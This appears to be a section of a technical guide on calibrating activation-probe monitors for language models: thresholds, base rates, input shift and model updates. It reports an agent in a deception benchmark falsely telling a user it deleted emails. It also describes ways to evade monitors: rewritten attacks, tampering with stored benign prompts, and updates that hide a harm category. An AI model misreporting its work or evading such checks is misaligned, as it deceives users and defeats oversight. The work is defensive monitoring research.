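A builder who must stay below a limit can choose a stricter threshold. If the threshold is the tenth-highest of 1,000 scores, there is about a 46% chance that the true rate exceeds 1%. Using the fifth-highest score instead lowers that chance to about 3%, but it also lowers the expected rate to 0.5% and makes the monitor catch less misbehavior.

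Kramár and colleagues instead chose thresholds for their Gemini probes by minimizing a weighted average of two error rates on their validation data, (50 × FPR + 5 × miss rate) / 55. The FPR is the false positive rate on ordinary traffic, and the miss rate is the share of attacks not flagged. With these weights, lowering the threshold is worthwhile only if it catches more than 10 extra percentage points of attacks for each percentage point it adds to the FPR. They chose these weights because real attacks are very rare. The method needs labeled attacks, so a builder with only benign examples can't use it.

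### When misbehavior is rare

Suppose a service handles a million conversations, 100 of them bad, and its monitor has a recall of 45% and an FPR of 1%. Feng and colleagues reported an average recall close to this for the best combined monitor they tested.

- True alarms: 100 × 45% = 45
- False alarms: 999,900 × 1% = 9,999

Only about one alarm in 223 is correct. If a reviewer spends five minutes on each, finding the 45 bad conversations takes more than 800 hours, and the monitor still misses the other 55.

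Better recall would hardly change the workload. At 90% recall, one alarm in 112 would be correct. For half the alarms to be correct at the original recall, the FPR would have to fall to 0.0045%, or about one false alarm per 22,000 benign conversations. Setting a threshold that strict from even 10 false alarms would require about 220,000 benign conversations.

The same monitor is much more useful where misbehavior is common. If 10,000 of the million conversations were bad, the monitor would raise 4,500 true alarms and 9,900 false ones, so almost a third of its alarms would be correct. A builder therefore needs a rough estimate of how common misbehavior is before deciding what an alarm should trigger.

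### High AUROC with low recall

Suppose two of 100 benign conversations score higher than every bad one, and the other 98 score lower than every bad one. The AUROC is 0.98. The monitor can catch every bad conversation at an FPR of 2%, but it catches none at 1%, because the threshold then has to be above one of the two high-scoring benign conversations, and therefore above every bad one.

*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar drop for a real probe. The benchmark gives language-model agents everyday tasks such as managing email or returning a purchase, and puts them under pressure to misreport the result. In one case, an agent ran out of permitted queries and deleted no emails, but told the user it had deleted all the eligible ones. A language model labeled which reports were deceptive by comparing them with records of the agents' actions.

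The researchers ran the transcripts through a second model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained probes on its activations. The probe for explicit false claims had an AUROC of 0.979 on 37 deceptive and 295 other transcripts from Gemini agents. It caught all 37 deceptive transcripts at an FPR of 5%, but only 56.8% at 2% and 18.9% at 1%. With so few deceptive transcripts, the 95% intervals are wide, about 41% to 71% at the 2% FPR and 10% to 34% at the 1% FPR.

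The false alarm rate for whole transcripts is probably higher than these percentages, because Zhang and colleagues set the rate per turn, though they measured recall per transcript. The benchmark's transcripts average 16 turns. If each honest turn had an independent 2% chance of a false alarm, 28% of honest 16-turn transcripts would contain at least one. A builder should set the threshold using the false alarm rate per turn if single turns trigger a review or block, and per transcript if whole transcripts do.

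### Changes in the inputs

Kramár and colleagues tested how well cyberattack probes for Gemini 2.5 Flash handled inputs unlike their training data. They trained the probes on short prompts and multi-turn conversations, but set the thresholds using short prompts alone. The long test prompts contained whole code repositories. The benign ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens, and the attack prompts also contained a harmful request before, after or among the repositories.

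The table compares five probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, prompted to act as a classifier. The last column covers attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had each rewritten as part of a story.

| Classifier | Long benign prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Rewritten attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over tokens | 0.5% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 70.5% | 47.6% |
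| Attention | 0.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 2.4% | 43.4% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 13.6% | 1.7% | 5.4% | 3.0% | 14.2% |
| Attention, highest 10-token window | 1.2% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 2.4% | 42.5% |
| Design found by AlphaEvolve | 1.7% | 4.8% | 32.1% | 11.3% | 27.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.7% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 8.7% | 20.7% |

The simplest probe averaged over all the tokens, which diluted the harmful request so much that the probe missed nearly every long attack. A probe that used the highest moving average caught almost all the long attacks but also flagged 13.6% of long benign prompts and 75.4% of harmless multi-turn conversations about cybersecurity.

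Two probe designs handled long prompts well without training on any. One computes an attention-weighted average in every window of 10 tokens and keeps the highest. The other came from AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and builds on the best versions. AlphaEvolve tried about 2,500 probe designs. An ordinary attention probe trained on long prompts also worked, missing 1.3% of long attacks, but was 22 times as expensive to train.

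Changing the design did not solve the other problems. The 10-token-window probe still missed 42.5% of the rewritten attacks and 26.3% of multi-turn attacks, even though its training data included multi-turn attacks. Its overall weighted error was only 2.64% despite these misses, which is a reason to report results for each kind of input separately. Kramár and colleagues conclude that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defense.

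Longer conversations tend to have higher maximum scores, so separate thresholds for different lengths might help a probe like the moving-average one. Kramár and colleagues used a single threshold for each probe. Each threshold needs its own benign set, so four length ranges with 1,000 conversations each would require 4,000 benign conversations.

#### Passing uncertain cases to a language model

A cascade needs a lower and an upper threshold because it passes only the probe's uncertain cases, those that score between the two, to a language model. Kramár and colleagues found that a cascade of their probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower error than Flash alone at about one fiftieth of the inference cost. Beyond a certain point, sending more cases to the language model increased the error. The uncertainty in these comparisons was large.

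A second stage could also reduce the false alarms in the base-rate example. Suppose a language model reviews all 10,044 alarms, clears 99% of the false ones and keeps 90% of the true ones. About 40 true alarms and 100 false ones would remain, few enough for people to read.

However, the language model never receives an attack that scores below the lower threshold. If inputs change so that attacks get lower scores, the cascade can miss more of them without any visible change in the language model's accuracy. The builder therefore has to recheck both thresholds.

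#### Unseen domains

The single-direction detector in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* had an average AUROC of 0.728 across eleven datasets, each held out of calibration in turn. Its AUROC ranged from 0.549 on legal questions to 0.917 on medical ones. A classifier that used only word frequencies had the same average, so the activations gave no overall advantage on unfamiliar data.

A threshold can fail in a new domain even when the detector still ranks examples well, so a builder who checks only the AUROC can miss the failure. In a separate test on 20 regulatory domains, moving the detector from one domain to another reduced the mean AUROC only from 0.952 to 0.943. A threshold set for an FPR of 5% produced a median FPR of 7% in the new domain, but for one in twenty domain pairs the FPR was at least 26%.

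Reference-based monitors have the same weakness. Ronchetti found that kNNGuard's activation score became much less accurate on long prompts. In experiments by Feng and colleagues, harmless Swahili conversations set off nearly constant false alarms until the reference set included some.

### Changes in the model

A builder may also have to recheck a monitor when the model changes, even if users and their requests stay the same. Companies regularly fine-tune their models or replace them with new versions. They also quantize them, which means storing the weights with fewer bits to save memory. Any of these changes can alter the activations the monitor reads.

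#### Quantization and fine-tuning

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes on Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, froze them, and tested them after 12 kinds of model update. The probes were trained to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information, and requests that a model should refuse. With six layers and five training runs per probe, this gave 2,520 results.

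| Update | Median change in AUROC | Lost at least 0.05 | Ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization, all methods | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA fine-tuning | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA merged into the weights | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| LoRA on a quantized model | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Duan suggests that quantization does less damage because it is meant to preserve the model's behavior, whereas fine-tuning can change the internal representation freely. The information probes need usually remains in the activations, since retraining the probes on the updated activations recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. The damage also depended on the task, with large drops in 57% of the results for personal information but only 8% of those for refusal.

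A small drop in AUROC can hide a larger drop in recall. For harmful requests, the median AUROC fell by only 0.024, while median recall at an FPR of 1% fell by 10 percentage points. The recall figure is rough because the test sets contained at most about 150 benign examples, so an FPR of 1% corresponds to at most one or two false positives.

Duan also tried a repair that needs no labels. It runs the same prompts through the old and new models and fits a matrix that maps the new activations back to the old ones, so the frozen probe can be applied to them. The repair worked in all 111 cases that needed it. However, Duan counted a repair as successful if it recovered half of the lost AUROC or brought AUROC above 0.70, so a repaired probe could still be noticeably worse than the original.

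#### The threshold can fail when the ranking does not

Unlike Duan, Shire and Kim measured what happens to the false positive rate (FPR) if the threshold also stays frozen. They trained linear probes to detect harmful prompts, set thresholds for an FPR of 1%, and tested the probes after 16 public updates to models with up to 9 billion parameters. They tested two of the updates on a second dataset as well, for a total of 18 tests.

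In the worst case, the update from Mistral-7B v0.1 to its instruction-tuned version, the FPR rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The AUROC fell by only 0.0058, from 0.9170 to 0.9112, and no other test had a larger change. The FPR at least doubled in 10 of the 18 tests. None of the 18 met Duan's criteria for a stale probe.

Suppose benign scores follow a standard normal distribution, so a threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of them. If an update raises every score by 1.3, benign or harmful, the same threshold flags about 15% of benign prompts. The AUROC stays the same because the ranking of prompts doesn't change.

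The scores can also fall. When Mistral-7B-Instruct went from version 0.1 to 0.2, the FPR dropped to about one twentieth of what it was, and recall fell from 73.8% to 36.5%. The AUROC barely changed, from 0.978 to 0.973. This kind of failure is easier to overlook because reviewers get fewer false alarms and have no reason to complain.

The first nine tests all started from base models, which had no instruction tuning, and produced eight of the 10 large increases in FPR. The other nine mostly started from instruction-tuned models, as a commercial update usually would, and produced two large increases and one large decrease. Shire and Kim caution that the two groups also used different prompt formats, so the type of update may not explain the difference.

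Even training meant to make a model safer can raise its monitor's false positive rate (FPR). Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral-7B v0.1 for 25 steps on safety data from PKU-SafeRLHF, and the FPR at the worst-affected layer rose to 21 times its target. The same amount of training on general instructions raised it to 1.6 times the target. Each result comes from a single training run.

#### Finding and repairing the change

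The simplest check is to run the stored benign prompts through the updated model and count how many reach the old threshold. Across 156 combinations of update, dataset and layer, this check detected 94% of the cases in which the FPR had doubled or halved, and cleared 89% of the others. A check based on two of Duan's AUROC criteria detected 2% of the doubled or halved cases.

If the rate has moved, the builder can set a new threshold from the same prompts. Shire and Kim did this with 1,000 stored benign prompts in the first nine tests, and the average FPR returned to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. Resetting the threshold needs no new labels and leaves the probe unchanged, but it doesn't necessarily restore recall. In the worst case above, recall was 39.6% before the update and 35.1% with the new threshold.

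Shire and Kim tried two kinds of mapping from the new activations back to the old ones, but this did not reliably repair the threshold. With the more flexible kind, the FPR was still off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in every test. A builder who uses such a mapping still has to measure the FPR.

The stored prompts also need protection from tampering. If an attacker replaces 10 of the 1,000 with harmful prompts that score very high, those 10 use up the entire 1% allowance, and the new threshold is above every benign prompt's score. In the experiments, the probe then detected at most 1.7% of harmful prompts.

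Benign prompts can't reveal every loss of detection. Shire and Kim simulated an attacker who controls the update and tries to hide one category of harm. For one of three categories, the attack succeeded in three of five training runs, undetected by either the AUROC check or an FPR estimate based on benign prompts. Testing with secret sets of 47 to 99 labeled harmful prompts per category revealed all three successful attacks, although they designed this check after seeing the attacks.

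### Updating a reference-based monitor

All the measurements of model updates above come from trained probes. Reference-based monitors are probably more fragile, although this is an inference. Their stored activations come from the old model, so after an update, the distance from a new input to the reference set includes the change in the model as well as any difference between the inputs.

Suppose an update adds the same vector δ to every activation. A linear probe's score changes by w · δ, which is zero if δ is perpendicular to the probe's direction w. The average squared Mahalanobis distance of benign inputs rises by δᵀΣ⁻¹δ, which is positive whichever direction δ points in.

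One of Shire and Kim's fine-tuning runs suggests how large the difference could be. Training on general instructions for 100 steps moved the average benign activation at one layer by about 17.5 standard deviations, almost perpendicular to the probe's direction. Even at the worst-affected layer, the probe's false positive rate was only 1.4 times its target.

If the 4,096 coordinates of the same activations were independent and Gaussian, a Mahalanobis monitor would originally give benign inputs an average squared distance of 4,096, and a threshold of about 4,310 would flag 1% of them. The update would raise the average by 17.5², or about 306, to about 4,400. The same threshold would then flag more than 80% of benign inputs. Real activations are correlated, so this number is only illustrative.

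For the same reason, Duan's reassuring results on quantization may not carry over, especially if the activations move in directions where the reference data hardly vary.

The remedy is to rebuild the monitor with the updated model:

1. Run the stored conversations through the new model and recompute the activations, the normalization, and any mean and covariance. If the monitor reads responses, have the new model answer the stored prompts, and review the answers before using them.
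2. Score separate benign conversations with the rebuilt monitor and set a new threshold.
3. Score the labeled bad examples again. The update may have changed how the monitor ranks them, and a new threshold can't correct that.

The first two steps need no examples of misbehavior, so rebuilding a novelty monitor may be easier than retraining a probe, if the builder has kept the conversation text.

### A schedule of checks

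Some checks should run continuously and others only after a change. On live traffic, where misbehavior is rare, the share of conversations that raise an alarm is close to the FPR. A million independent conversations at an FPR of 1% would raise about 10,000 alarms, and chance alone would move that number by only about 100 in either direction. A rise to 12,000 would therefore mean that the inputs, the model or the amount of misbehavior had changed. The intervals below are starting points for a busy service.

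| When | Check | Failure it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Every day | Alarm rate, overall and by language, length and task | A sudden change in inputs, or a group of users who trigger most of the alarms |
| Every week | Human review of random samples of flagged and unflagged conversations | Too few correct alarms, or misbehavior that the monitor misses |
| Every month | FPR on newly reviewed benign conversations | A threshold that no longer fits current use |
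| Before any model update, including quantization | Share of stored benign prompts that reach the old threshold | A shift in scores that AUROC does not reveal |
| Before any model update | Recall on secret labeled examples, for each type of misbehavior | Lost detection, including a deliberate attack on one category |
| Before a change to the system prompt, chat format or tools | FPR and recall on stored conversations in the new format | Scores that respond to the format |
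| After a change to the serving software | Activations for a few fixed inputs, compared with saved copies | A hook that reads the wrong layer or position |
| After any addition to the reference set | Scores of known bad examples before and after | Misbehavior that now looks normal |
| Before setting a new threshold | Comparison of the stored benign set with a protected copy | Tampering that would raise the threshold |
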